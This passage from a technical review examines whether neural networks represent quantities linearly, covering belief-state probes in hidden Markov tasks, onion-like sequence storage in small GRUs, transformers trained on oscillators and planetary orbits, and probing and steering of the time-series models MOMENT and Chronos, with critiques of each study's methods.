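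One of their processes, Bloch Walk, is closer to physical dynamics than Mess3 is. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate it. Its most compact description is the state of a single quantum bit, which in this case is a point on a disc that moves with each token. The networks run on ordinary computers, and the error in recovering the point fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs of training. Many different models can generate the same data, which makes the target ambiguous, but Riechers and colleagues note that the beliefs of the smallest model are unique up to a linear transformation, which a linear regression can absorb.

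These are small networks trained on the process itself. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov process. They used 40 processes, most of them new. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted to the last 5,000 positions had peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

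Some of that score is unrelated to the process. Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the previous one. They then tried to decode the beliefs that an observer expecting the full process would have formed from those letters. R² was still surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes. It was usually higher for sequences from the actual process, and the gap varied across processes roughly as the theory predicts, so the gap is better evidence than the score. The score is also hard to interpret for very short sequences. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a different pattern of R² for sequences of four tokens, because so few distinct beliefs are possible at that length.

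Balcells and colleagues tested whether the network uses the beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not done. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, especially when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But the next-token probabilities are part of the belief, so the edit may work only because it changes them. Balcells and colleagues therefore also moved the belief in directions that don't change the next-token probabilities. The change persisted in later layers, but whether it affects predictions further ahead is unresolved.

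### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave recurrent networks a simpler task. The network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and has to repeat the sequence. As it repeats the sequence, it receives each output as its next input. All its information about the sequence has to fit in one vector, its state after the last token.

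The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), which update their state h according to

h(t) = (1 − z)·h(t−1) + z·u

where u is a vector computed from the new token and the old state, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates snap shut at different positions, so each position gets its own part of the state. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually together. If the gate falls from 0.6 at the first token to 0.2 at the second, the first token ends up with a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the second with 0.2. Each token's position is then encoded by its size. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next one.

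They also built a toy model of the mechanism, in which each token has a fixed vector that is multiplied by a scale for its position, and each position's scale is 0.4 times the one before. With only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and sequences of length two, the stored state is the first token's vector plus 0.4 times the second's.

| Sequence | State |
| --- | --- |
| b, b | (0, 1.4) |
| b, a | (0.4, 1) |
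| a, b | (1, 0.4) |
| a, a | (1.4, 0) |

To repeat "a, b", the network starts from (1, 0.4). The first coordinate is larger, so it outputs a. It then receives a as input and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.4). The second coordinate is now larger, so it outputs b. This works for longer sequences if each token's scale is less than half the previous one's, because all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one.

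All four states lie on a straight line. A linear classifier can easily read the first token, which is b for the first two states and a for the last two. But the second token goes b, a, b, a along the line, so no linear classifier can get more than three of the four right. Steering along the line from "b, b" changes the second token, then both tokens, then the second again. Edits in this same direction can still change either token correctly every time, with their length determining which one changes. Adding (0.4, −0.4) changes the second token from b to a, and adding (1, −1) does the same for the first.

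### Linear and magnitude-based interventions

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a linear code. They trained a rotation of the network's state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. Then they replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence's state and checked whether the network output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. In a second version, they assigned dimensions to pairs of adjacent tokens instead of single tokens.

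The magnitude-based intervention learns a vector for each token and a scale for each position, which can differ between units of the state. To replace one token with another, it adds the difference between their vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a linear probe used to decode the whole sequence from the state at once.

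| Units | Repeat task | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Magnitude | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The single-token and magnitude columns aren't quite comparable, because the single-token test can change several positions at once. The pair test changes one token at a time, as the magnitude test does, and it also fails almost completely in the two smallest networks. When Csordás and colleagues prevented the scale from decaying exponentially with position, the magnitude intervention's accuracy fell to 21%.

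The magnitude intervention also works in the large networks, where each position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates there also close in order, so a set of different scales can imitate them. The intervention's success alone therefore does not establish an onion representation. The case for one in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods there.

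Using a small MLP, a more flexible probe, didn't help much. In the networks with 64 units, it reached 4% when decoding the whole sequence at once. A new GRU trained to decode the state reached 25% without its own outputs as input and 98% with them. A probe designed to decode and remove one token at a time reached 97%. So the state did contain the information, but an MLP probe, the standard check for nonlinear information, would have missed nearly all of it.

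The small networks fail the measurement form of the hypothesis but partly satisfy the intervention form, because adding a suitable vector changes a chosen token and usually leaves the others unchanged. However, the experimenter must know which token is already there, whereas a separate subspace for each position would let one overwrite the contents without knowing them. The toy state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position, so it is an extreme case of the difference between linear storage and linear recovery that Garg and colleagues described.

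Csordás and colleagues claim only to have refuted the strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions. They accept that there is ample evidence for linear features elsewhere, and their own larger networks provide more. They note that an onion representation suits tasks that retrieve items in forward or reverse order, but can't serve as a general memory. It is unknown whether it is useful in more realistic tasks.

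### Why the results differ

The architecture doesn't explain the difference, because both results came from GRUs. Riechers and colleagues found linearly represented belief states in GRUs with 64 units per layer. Csordás and colleagues found an onion representation in a GRU with the same number of units, although the GRUs in the first study had four layers and the regression used all of them. Csordás and colleagues also found that larger GRUs switched to a linear code.

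Capacity matters more. A Mess3 belief needs only two dimensions, while the repeat task has about 300 combinations of token and position by Csordás and colleagues' count. A small network can avoid giving each combination its own direction by reusing 30 token directions at different scales. But capacity doesn't fully explain the difference either. When they trained networks with 64 units that didn't receive their own outputs during the repetition, the networks still solved the task, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 1% to 89%, and that of the linear intervention on pairs rose from 1% to 95%. So 64 units were enough for a largely linear code, and the small networks used an onion code only when they received their own outputs, which let them remove the stored tokens one at a time.

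When a network's hidden state is small, what it must read out at the next step therefore seems to determine whether it stores information linearly. To repeat a sequence, a network needs only one token at a time, so the other tokens don't have to be linearly readable until their turn. Probabilities in a belief can't be read out one at a time like this, because Bayes' rule uses all of them at once.

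*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate case in a transformer trained on Mess3. The activations between the attention step and the MLP that follows it form a fractal, but not the same one that the beliefs form. For each past token, attention adds one of three vectors, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance. In one example, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55. This resembles an onion, since a token has the same direction wherever it occurs and a size that depends on its position. But the ratio is above one half, so older tokens can together outweigh the newest, and no step removes tokens one by one. The MLP converts the sum into the belief. Whether a linear probe finds the belief can therefore depend on where in the layer it is applied.

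### Recurrent and state-space forecasters

Recurrent forecasters and state-space models, a newer type of recurrent network, also have to compress the past into a state of fixed size. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with state-space models in mind. They suspect that LSTMs can learn onion representations and think state-space models and transformers might too, but they tested none of these.

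There is reason to expect fewer onion representations when the inputs are real numbers. Peeling works because the decoder can match the outer layer to one of 30 known tokens and subtract it exactly. Suppose a network stores the values 1 and 0.5 along a single direction, at scales of 1 and 0.4. The total is 1.2, but the values 1.2 and 0 give the same total, so no decoder could tell the two pairs apart. Adding a second unit with scales of 1 and 0.8 would solve the problem, since its total is 1.4 and (1.4 − 1.2)/0.4 = 0.5, but this readout is linear. Storing arbitrary real values at different scales therefore either loses information or, with enough different scales, leaves the values linearly readable.

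The risk is greater for a recurrent model that rounds its inputs to a fixed set of bins and feeds its forecasts back in. Chronos does both, but it is a transformer and can use attention to look up earlier values, so packing them into one vector is less necessary. Some forecasting also resembles the repeat task, since a good forecast of a strongly seasonal series such as electricity demand may largely repeat last week's values in order. If a linear probe can't find those values in a small recurrent model's state, the next step should be to try a decoder that extracts them one at a time. Retraining the model without feedback would then show whether the feedback is responsible for how the values are encoded.

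## Transformers trained on oscillators and orbits

A mass on a spring is one of the simplest physical systems with continuous values, and its equation suggests a few quantities that a network might compute to forecast the motion. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers on such systems and asked which numerical method the networks use.

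### Candidate methods for the harmonic oscillator

The harmonic oscillator obeys

d²x/dt² + 2γ·dx/dt + w²·x = 0

where x is the position, w is the natural frequency in radians per unit of time, and γ is the damping. With γ = 0, the mass oscillates for ever. Kantamneni and colleagues trained networks of 25 sizes, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 numbers per activation. Each training series listed 65 positions and velocities at equal intervals d, and the network had to predict the next pair. Both w and d varied between series, and the network received neither, so it had to infer what it needed from the earlier points.

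If v is the velocity, the rate of change of the state (x, v) is a 2 × 2 matrix A times the state, and A depends only on w and γ. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard methods of stepping forward by d:

- The linear multistep method adds up several past states and their rates of change. It needs the matrix Ad.
- The Taylor expansion uses higher and higher derivatives of the latest state. It needs the powers of Ad.
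- The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a single matrix, e^(Ad), which gives the exact answer for any d.

They call such a matrix an intermediate, a quantity the network computes that is neither an input nor an output. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that any particular intermediate exists. Suppose a network is given one example (x₁, y₁) of y = (slope)·x and must predict y for a new input x₂. It can compute the slope y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁, in which case it never represents the slope.

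### Frequency or its cosine

Without damping, the matrix exponential gives

x(n+1) = cos(wd)·x(n) + (sin(wd)/w)·v(n)

v(n+1) = −w·sin(wd)·x(n) + cos(wd)·v(n)

Stepping backwards from x(n) gives the first equation with a minus sign before the velocity term. Adding the two versions eliminates the velocity:

x(n+1) = 2cos(wd)·x(n) − x(n−1)

A network given only positions therefore needs cos(wd), not w. The table shows the case where the network stores this cosine along a direction, with d = 1. The third column gives the output of a linear probe for w that is exact at w = 0.5 and w = 1.5, and the last column shows the effect of steering the cosine down by 0.2.

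| Frequency w | cos(wd) | Probe's estimate of w | w after steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.540 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.071 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Equal steps in frequency produce unequal steps in the cosine, so the probe is wrong in the middle and the same edit raises the frequency by anything from 0.20 to 0.33. The probe's error is still fairly small when wd is spread evenly from 0 to π, where the best linear probe for w has an R² of 96/π⁴, about 0.99. The worse problem is that the cosine starts rising again after π, so when wd is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, the R² falls to exactly 0.

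In the oscillator experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues drew d evenly between zero and one full period, so wd was spread evenly from 0 to 2π at every frequency. The cosine then contains no information about w, and the two sine terms average to zero at every frequency. Even if a network stored all four entries of the matrix exponential perfectly, a linear probe on those entries would predict w with an R² of 0. Yet the entries determine w, since dividing −w·sin(wd) by sin(wd)/w gives −w². Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem by probing for the matrices.

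### Criteria for showing that a network uses a method

They developed their tests on the simpler task of continuing y = (slope)·x. They used an ordinary linear probe and what they call a Taylor probe, which looks for a combination a₁I + a₂I² + … of powers of the intermediate I that is a linear function of the activation. The Taylor probe can therefore find I even when the network stores a non-linear function of it. They also ran a reverse probe, which predicts the activation from the intermediate, to measure how much of the activation's variance the intermediate accounts for.

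They proposed four criteria for concluding that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variance of some activation.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They describe the first two as correlational, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The third is still a regression, so calling it causal seems too strong.

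In the slope task, larger networks usually encoded the slope linearly, a few networks encoded its square, and many of the smaller ones encoded neither. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set the slope to 0.5, they succeeded fully in 4 of 25 networks and partly in another 5. In the networks that encoded the square, the edit produced slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square. Whether a network encoded the slope or its square therefore affected its output as well as the probe's score.

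### Results with and without damping

For the oscillator, they used only linear probes. The table gives the best R² for the first and third criteria, the correlation between encoding and performance for the second, and the share of networks that passed a basic intervention test for the fourth. In each pair, the first number is for undamped oscillators and the second is for underdamped ones, whose oscillations gradually die away.

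| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Readable | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2. Tied to performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| 3. Explains activations | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

The intervention test replaced a whole activation with the reverse probe's reconstruction of it, which contains only the intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a constant guess, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. The test then altered d or w, recalculated the intermediate and inserted the result. The forecasts followed the altered values best when the intermediate came from the matrix exponential.

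The other two methods also score fairly well on the first three criteria, probably because the exponential is a sum of powers of Ad. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two methods' intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real networks. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.66 for an intermediate even if the network may never use the corresponding method.

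This is good evidence that networks trained on undamped oscillators make their predictions from the information in the matrix exponential, but weaker evidence that they multiply the state by that matrix. The coefficient in the position-only formula, 2cos(wd), is twice a diagonal entry of the matrix, so a network using that formula would pass some of the same tests. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the networks may use other methods as well.

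Most of the evidence disappears when the oscillator is damped. Together, the three intermediates explain less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method other than those tested, or may not need to be as precise because the motion dies away. They also trained these networks with much shorter time steps, at most a thirteenth of a period, which makes approximate methods more accurate.

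Networks trained only on underdamped oscillators could nevertheless forecast overdamped ones, which return to rest without oscillating. The position-only formula suggests a possible reason. With damping, it becomes

x(n+1) = 2e^(−γd)·cos(w′d)·x(n) − e^(−2γd)·x(n−1)

where w′ = √(w² − γ²). In the overdamped case, the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine, but the next position is still a weighted sum of the last two. A network that infers the two weights from earlier points can carry on as before, whereas one that stores a frequency has no frequency to store. Probing for those two weights would be a cheap way to test this.

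### Models trained on planetary orbits

Oscillators have linear equations, so the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one. Koopman theory extends this to some non-linear systems by changing the coordinates. Gravity is non-linear. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Either description allows good forecasts of a single planet's motion, so accuracy alone can't show which one a network has learned.

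Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned all its weights on new tasks with little data. In one test, the correct answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

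In another test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

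Vafa and colleagues preferred this method to linear probes because a probe can't show which of several readable descriptions of the state the model uses. But if a model fails their test by generalising badly after fine-tuning, its original activations may still have contained the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. The model of Vafa and colleagues rounds each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with a random embedding, so the model has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the trained embeddings, a linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit split into four clusters. In tests on sine waves, using fewer bins or more data improved the spatial map in the embeddings. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity,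 because a model can't compute the force without an accurate distance. That judgment seems too strong, since later layers could correct the map.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on unrounded coordinates with squared error, adding noise to the inputs so that the models learned to correct their own errors. These models predicted better than the ones trained on binned coordinates. What they represented depended on how many past positions they received. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second kind, which predicted better, Keplerian.

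The labels claim more than the probes can establish. For a short time step d, the acceleration at step n is approximately

(r(n+1) − 2r(n) + r(n−1))/d²

where r(n) is the planet's position vector. This is a linear function of three positions. If a network's activations contain its two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, all in linear form, a linear probe can read the force whether or not the network ever used an inverse-square law. Steering the force and checking that the orbit bends accordingly would be a better test of whether a model is Newtonian.

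A result from *JEPA-Anything* (2026) has a similar problem. The model predicts future states in a learned internal space, here from positions and velocities. The frequencies of its internal components scale as orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. But the simulated planets obey that law, and any activation that repeats once per orbit has the planet's own period, so an untrained network would probably show the same relation.

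### Reading frozen models or adapting them

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. Its method, PhyIP, freezes the model, fits one linear probe for all time steps and tests it on systems with parameters outside the training range. The paper repeats the orbital experiment of Vafa and colleagues and compares several ways of getting the force from the model.

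| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen model (PhyIP) | 0.91 | 25% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12% |
| Small neural network on frozen model | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

The linear probe worked best around the model's tenth layer. In earlier layers, the small neural network did better, so the model's representation of the force seems to become more linear with depth. Fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers, where the planet's speed and distance became harder to read but the mass did not. As in the original experiment, the fine-tuning data contained only stars of mass 1, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses. More varied fine-tuning data might therefore have done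 less damage.

These results show that poor performance after fine-tuning is not evidence that a model fails to represent the force, but they don't show that the model learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on distance and mass, whereas the true law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. An average error of 25% is also large for a model that predicts positions almost perfectly.

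Internò and colleagues also applied PhyIP to networks that simulate fluids, with total internal energy as the target. In a turbulent layer of gas, the best model gave a correlation of 0.83, against 0.32 for raw inputs, and symbolic regression returned 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. But pressure is one of the model's inputs. The raw-input probe did badly because it had a separate weight for every grid cell, while PhyIP used the same weights in every cell and added up the results. Shared weights on the raw inputs would have predicted the energy almost perfectly. The probe therefore shows little more than that the activations retain the pressure.

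All the networks predicted the supernova simulation poorly, and PhyIP found correlations of at most about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the model learned the new task from the labels. Fine-tuning can thus hide what a model has already learned, as with the orbits, or teach it something new.

### Energy as a readable quantity

Energy is a natural candidate for a learned physical concept, because it stays constant while position and velocity change. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks that predict motion use it. One network predicted a pendulum's next state from its angle and velocity. A linear probe read the energy from the network's hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the hidden layer's component along the probe's direction with its value from another state. The resulting change in the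 output had a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy between the two states.

This is expected, since the angle and velocity are enough to determine the next state. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on the energy, the correlation was 0.97. They found the same contrast in Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. Kinetic energy was readable with an R² of 0.92, but overwriting it had almost no systematic effect on the forecast (0.06).

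There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. An effect that changes sign with the state could produce a correlation near zero. For example, extra energy moves a pendulum further to the right on one swing and further to the left on the next. One of the reported correlations is −1.02, which is impossible. Energy also isn't always readable from the network. For a simulated wave, the network trained to predict the next state had an R² for energy of only 0.13. Liao and Cao note that their edit would miss any copies of the energy that a network may store along other directions. The pendulum result is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that a perfect probe score means a network uses the quantity.

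Language models can forecast oscillators too. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as digits, and asked it to continue the series. Its forecasts improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps. Individual numbers in its activations correlated with the kinetic, potential and total energy. The correlations with kinetic and potential energy were strongest in the middle layers. Features from sparse autoencoders showed similar correlations, with no notable advantage over the raw activations.

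The result for total energy is the hardest to interpret because energy is constant within a trajectory. Each analysis used 20 trajectories, so there were only 20 different energy values to match. If the model's activations also stayed nearly constant within each trajectory, the best match among the 5,120 numbers in each activation could reach a correlation of roughly 0.7 by chance. Song and colleagues used random values as a control, but this is fair only if each trajectory keeps a single random value throughout.

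Song and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the forecast was to each number in the activations. In successful forecasts, the numbers that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have more influence, but this wasn't true for position. This suggests that the model uses something related to energy. It needn't contradict the pendulum result, because Qwen3 is given only positions and has to infer the rest. But they did not try steering, because they found it unclear how to construct a steering direction for a physical quantity that is neither binary nor categorical.

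## Probing and steering the time-series models MOMENT and Chronos

Researchers have steered pretrained time-series models by computing the difference in activations between two classes of series, such as flat lines and sine waves, and adding it to the model's activations. Others have used regression to look for quantities such as slope and frequency in the activations. Both approaches depend on how the model preprocesses its input, because MOMENT and Chronos discard some of these quantities before the first layer.

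### How the two models take in numbers

Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) trained MOMENT, a transformer, to fill in gaps in numerical series. The model takes 512 values, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation and cuts the result into 64 patches of eight values each. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the largest version. During training, a placeholder replaces a random 30% of the patches, and the model reconstructs the missing values.

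In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) adapted the language model T5 to time series with as few changes as possible. Chronos-T5 divides a series by the average of its absolute values and rounds each result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced bin centers between −15 and 15. Two special tokens, one for padding and one for the end of a series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. Each bin has its own learned vector, and the network predicts the probability that the next value falls in each bin. To forecast, it draws a bin according to these probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats.

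The training loss does not depend on the distance between bins. If the correct bin is number 2,000, the loss is the same whether the model gives a certain probability to bin 2,001 or to bin 3,000. Ansari and colleagues found that the forecasts still spread over neighbouring bins, so the model must learn something about their order from the data.

A linear feature in Chronos-T5 is therefore a feature of a model that reads and writes discrete symbols. It says less about continuous-valued networks than the same result in MOMENT would. But MOMENT gets some linear features for free. The slope of the best straight line through eight values is a weighted sum of them:

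slope = (−3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 0.5x₅ + 1.5x₆ + 2.5x₇ + 3.5x₈)/42

A matrix with eight inputs and 1,024 outputs almost always preserves all eight values, even if its entries are random, so a linear probe can read the slope within a patch before the first layer runs. In Chronos-T5, as in the orbit model with binned coordinates, training has to arrange the bin vectors before a probe can read even the value.

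The rescaling also removes information. Goswami and colleagues point out that MOMENT can't distinguish two series that differ only by a vertical shift. Chronos-T5 keeps the shift but can lose small variations around it. For a sine wave of amplitude 1 around a level of 50, the average absolute value is 50, so neighbouring bins are 0.37 apart in the original units and the whole wave fits into about six bins.

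### Separating lines from sine waves

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether such models represent simple patterns as directions. They generated flat, rising and falling lines, and sine waves with and without a trend. For each layer and each token (a patch in MOMENT, a single value in Chronos), they trained a linear classifier to tell two classes apart. To find out where the classes separate best, they calculated Fisher's discriminant ratio:

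(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the two classes, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. Averages of 0 and 10, with both variances equal to 1, would give a ratio of 50. They then rescaled the ratios to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled ratios show where the separation is greatest but not how large it is.

The classes were linearly separable in the largest MOMENT model, but only at certain layers and patches. The first and last patches were enough to tell rising lines from falling ones, but the classifier needed the whole series to tell flat lines from sine waves. Wiliński and colleagues found no particular place where the model distinguishes amplitudes, and suggest that the normalisation is responsible.

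The normalised input accounts for some of this. Normalisation turns every rising line into one that runs from about −1.73 to 1.73, and every falling line into the reverse. The two differ most at the ends and cross in the middle, so a classifier on the raw patches would also do best at the ends.

The normalisation causes a bigger problem for the experiment. The flat lines have heights between −30 and 30, and all become a row of zeros. The trendless sine waves all have an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128, and differ only in height, so they become the same wave. The rising lines have slopes between 0.5 and 1, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them identical. If the data follow the published formulas, which contain no noise, and fill MOMENT's window of 512 values, the model receives only one input for each of these classes. The denominator of Fisher's ratio would then be practically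 zero, so the real data may have contained some variation that the formulas leave out. But if that variation was small, the classifiers only had to separate one point from another, which is possible in any network that maps the two inputs to different activations.

These results therefore don't show that slope or frequency varies along a direction. Frequency never varied in the published ranges, and the differences in slope never reached MOMENT's first layer. More varied data alone wouldn't show this, because a two-class test can succeed however the network arranges the examples within each class. The network could put slow and fast waves in any order, as long as they stayed on the opposite side of a boundary from the lines.

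Goswami and colleagues had already varied the frequency of sine waves from 1 to 32 and, in separate experiments, varied their trend, scale and phase. They plotted MOMENT's activations in two dimensions and saw that the activations changed with each factor. This is closer to what the hypothesis requires, but they didn't measure how well a linear function of the activations predicts the frequency.

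### Turning a flat line into a wave

To steer the models, Wiliński and colleagues took the median activations for the sine waves at every layer and token and subtracted those for the flat lines. They multiplied the difference by a strength λ and added it at the same layers and tokens while the model ran on a flat line. MOMENT then reconstructed a wave, and Chronos forecast one. Adding the difference between rising and flat lines produced an upward trend, and adding an equal mixture of the two differences produced a rising wave.

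Steering MOMENT worked well at a strength of λ = 1, but Chronos needed about 0.1. Strengths above 2 could produce meaningless output. Steering with means worked as well as with medians, but steering a single token didn't produce the intended pattern. The evidence is mostly example plots, in which moving averages smooth out noise in the steered output.

The success of the wave experiment on MOMENT is less surprising than it looks. If every flat line is the same input and every wave is the same input, then adding the difference between their activations at the first layer, with λ = 1, replaces the flat line's activations with exactly those of the wave. The later layers would then produce a wave without further steering, as they would if the wave had been the input.

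The steering intervention adds a separate vector for each of 64 patches at each of 24 layers, or more than 1.5 million numbers in total. A direction for periodicity in the usual sense would be a single vector that has the same effect wherever the experimenter adds it. One cycle of a wave with a period of 128 time steps spans 16 patches, and each patch needs its own part of the wave. This would explain why steering one token fails, and it is also what one would expect if the network stores the wave's phase on a circle.

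The rising wave is better evidence because the mixture combines two differences, neither of which came from rising waves. In MOMENT, the input matrix is linear and each layer adds its result to what it receives, so some of this additivity could come directly from the inputs. That explanation doesn't apply to Chronos, because the vector for a bin isn't the sum of the vectors for two smaller values. Its flat lines are also at either 1 or −1 after scaling, and its sine waves differ somewhat with their height. Steering Chronos therefore gives the study's strongest support for the intervention form of the hypothesis, although only for whole patterns.

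Wiliński and colleagues also tested steering on real heartbeats, using MOMENT with a classifier that labels each heartbeat as normal or abnormal. Steering changed the label of all 30 normal heartbeats in the test to abnormal. If the classifier reads the steered activations directly, moving them from the middle of one class towards the middle of the other would almost guarantee this result. A cardiologist's opinion of the steered heartbeats would be more informative.

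The same method could test for a frequency direction. One could subtract the activations of slow waves from those of fast waves, using random phases so that individual peaks cancel out, and add half the difference to a slow wave's activations. If frequency varies along a direction, the output should have an intermediate frequency. Wiliński and colleagues interpolated between a wave and a trend, not between two frequencies.

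### Predicting the parameters of a series

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, used regression instead of classification. They generated seven types of series, which they call concepts, and tried to predict the parameters used to generate each one.

| Concept | Series | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AR(1) | each value is φ times the previous one, plus noise | φ, size of the noise |
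| Trend | a straight line plus noise | slope, size of the noise |
| Level shift | noise that jumps once | size and time of the jump |
| Random walk | each value is the previous one plus a drift and noise | drift, size of the noise |
| Variance shift | noise whose spread changes once | time of the change, both spreads |
| Spectral | several sine waves plus noise | frequencies, amplitudes, phases |
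| Time warp | a sine wave with a randomly stretched time axis | frequency, phase, strength of the warp |

They ran each series through the frozen models, combined the activations from all positions into one vector per layer, and fitted a linear regression on 80% of the series. The score was the mean squared error on the other 20%.

Errors were lowest for the coefficient φ, the slope of a trend and the level shift, and highest for the spectral and time-warp parameters. Chronos did better than MOMENT on all seven concepts. Most concepts reached their best score by about the second layer, although variance shifts continued to improve in later layers. When Pandey and colleagues shortened the series, the deeper layers lost more accuracy than the early ones, which suggests the deeper layers use a longer stretch of the past.

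The result for φ is the most interesting of these because a linear probe on the raw values can't recover it. Turning a series upside down leaves φ unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum of its values. A network therefore has to do something nonlinear, such as multiplying neighbouring values and averaging the products, before a linear probe can recover φ. Normalisation doesn't affect φ either. The experiment doesn't include an untrained baseline.

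The slope result is harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues rescaled each trend series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, a steep line and a shallow line look much the same except for the noise. The table shows this for a series of 512 values with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Original slope | Slope after rescaling | Noise after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
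| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.0064 | 0.32 |
| 0.04 | 0.0067 | 0.17 |

When the original slope quadruples, the slope after rescaling increases by only 19%, while the noise falls by 70%. A probe that predicts the original slope might therefore be relying on the amount of noise. The series with level shifts, variance shifts and random walks were left in their original units because their scale carries the signal. But MOMENT and Chronos rescale their inputs, so doubling both the noise and the jump leaves the rescaled input unchanged, apart from rounding in Chronos.

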